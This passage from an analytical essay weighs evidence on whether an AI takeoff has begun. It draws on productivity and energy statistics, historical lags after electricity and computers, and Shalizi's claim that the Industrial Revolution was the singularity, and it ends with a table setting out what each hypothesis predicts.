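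Progress in batteries and other materials is easier to track. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, or roughly 16% a year. If ten years of progress at that rate happened in one year, the price would fall by more than 80%, and carmakers would notice. Clark expects automated laboratories to speed up work on batteries and fuel cells, but he gave no figure for how much faster that work now goes.

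In the Stanford lab's data, total US energy consumption is growing at close to its historical average rate, while electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual. The faster growth in electricity generation is about what you would expect from the boom in building data centres, which use a lot of electricity.

US productivity figures make it hard to believe that general-purpose robots are already transforming factories in the country where most of the takeoff claims come from. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that US factories produced 0.1% less per hour worked in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Their productivity has grown by 0.3% a year since late 2019, compared with a long-run average of 2%. However, roughly half of the world's new industrial robots go to China, so American figures could miss a change that started there.

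As a broader sign, Clark suggested that AI might change how often people invent "entirely new general purpose technologies" that create industries around themselves, as the internet did. Technologies of that importance have usually arrived decades apart. If one arrived every year, it would be hard to deny that something like a singularity had happened, although people often take years to recognise which inventions matter.

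### How long the wider effects could lag

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and persuading people and organisations to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model affects the economy only once it has passed through all three. A laboratory could therefore make ten years' progress in a single year while hospitals, courts and building sites changed at their usual pace.

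Electricity and computers both raised productivity only after long delays. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity in American factories didn't surge until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory around the flow of work. Computers took less time, but Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

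Clark and others who think a takeoff has begun could best reply that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about the wider economy. AI companies can use a new model the day they finish training it, so AI research can speed up without anyone else adopting AI. Slow adoption elsewhere could even make the eventual change more abrupt, if AI improves enormously before most firms have reorganised. AI also needs no new wiring, since it runs on computers that people already own, and it can do some of the work of reorganising a firm.

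The two positions are compatible because, as Davidson pointed out, AI's capabilities and its impact can take off at different speeds. Something unusual could be happening in the laboratory even while adoption is slow, so laboratory results don't show that an economic transition is complete.

The lag can still be used to excuse poor productivity figures. Fortune reported one popular explanation, the J-curve, in which measured productivity falls before it rises. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves 10 of them from production to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 for a year and then jumps to 120. A poor year fits this theory as well as a good one does, so the theory is testable only if its supporters say when the upturn should arrive.

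A reasonable deadline depends on the effect. In AI research, where the developers are the users, a lag of more than a year or so would be hard to explain. For the economy as a whole, five years from Clark's lecture seems fair. He promised a faster pace "in the coming years", which doesn't naturally mean the 40 years that the history of electricity might suggest. Companies also usually write off AI chips over five or six years, so money spent in 2026 has to earn a return by the early 2030s. For new drugs and power stations, ten years would be more realistic.

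One test is whether US productivity growth averages above 3.5% over any three years by the end of 2031, a pace faster than in any decade since 1947. If you now give even odds that a takeoff with wide economic effects has begun, and think the test has a 70% chance of being passed in such a takeoff and a 10% chance under continued progress without a takeoff, a failure would lower your probability to 25%. A second failure five years later would lower it much further. Success would likewise count against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the transformation to take decades.

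### A singularity that ended in 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity already happened, that it was the Industrial Revolution, and that it "was over by the close of 1918." He goes through the usual criteria. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses couldn't predict. It transformed how people lived and thought, overcame old limits of distance and time, and joined people to machines. It also created vast inhuman systems for processing information, by which he means markets and bureaucracies.

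Shalizi's idea that the industrial revolution was the Singularity, which he calls a "semi-crank pet notion", is a useful test of the word "complete". Someone born in 1800 who lived to see railways, telegraphs and factory towns would have had good reason to say the old world had gone. Yet world economic growth was faster around 1970 than at any time in the nineteenth century. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's idea, divides the transformation into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. Rostow thought Britain had finished its take-off by about 1803, because growth had become normal there.

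The same transformation ended in 1803, 1918 or 2010, depending on whether the test is self-sustaining growth in one country, the upheaval in people's lives or how long its consequences took to play out. It never finished by Nordhaus's boundary, since world growth has never come near 20% a year. Nor did it reach even adequacy, one of Cotra's milestones, because the factories of 1918 would have stopped without their workers, as would almost all factories today.

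An AI takeoff could be just as hard to date. People might reasonably call it complete when AI outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task, when AI and robots can expand their own production without people, or when the economy reaches Nordhaus's boundary. These events could be years apart, and the last might never happen if people chose slower economic growth.

The table below shows what each hypothesis predicts. Its "complete" column covers the economy and physical technology as well as AI's abilities, so someone who means only that superintelligence exists can ignore the last four rows. The 3.5% threshold for US productivity is only a suggestion. World growth, drugs and batteries would look much the same for several years whether a takeoff had just begun or AI was merely continuing to progress. The pace of AI research should differ between those two cases sooner.

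| Observation | Continued progress | Takeoff begun | Takeoff complete | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Steady, with occasional jumps | Keeps rising even if chips and staff grow no faster | No longer depends on human researchers | About twice its earlier pace at Anthropic; no clear second speed-up in METR's public series |
| AI research without people | Stops or nearly stops | Keeps more of its pace with each new generation of models | Goes faster than with people | Probably stops within weeks (Cotra, April) |
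| Tasks at which AI beats the best humans | Some | More each year | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Some, but the best public models still fail at ordinary office work |
| Chip and power production without people | Stops | Stops at first | Continues and expands | Stops |
| US productivity growth | About 1.5% to 2.5% a year | Similar at first, then above 3.5% by about 2031 | Stops being meaningful, as production needs hardly any human work | 2.4% |
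| World economic growth | About 3% a year | About 3% at first, then above 5% | 20% or more | 3.1% |
| Drugs, batteries and robots | About a year's progress each year | Similar at first, then faster | Decades of progress each year | AI-designed drugs in trials; no measured speed-up overall |
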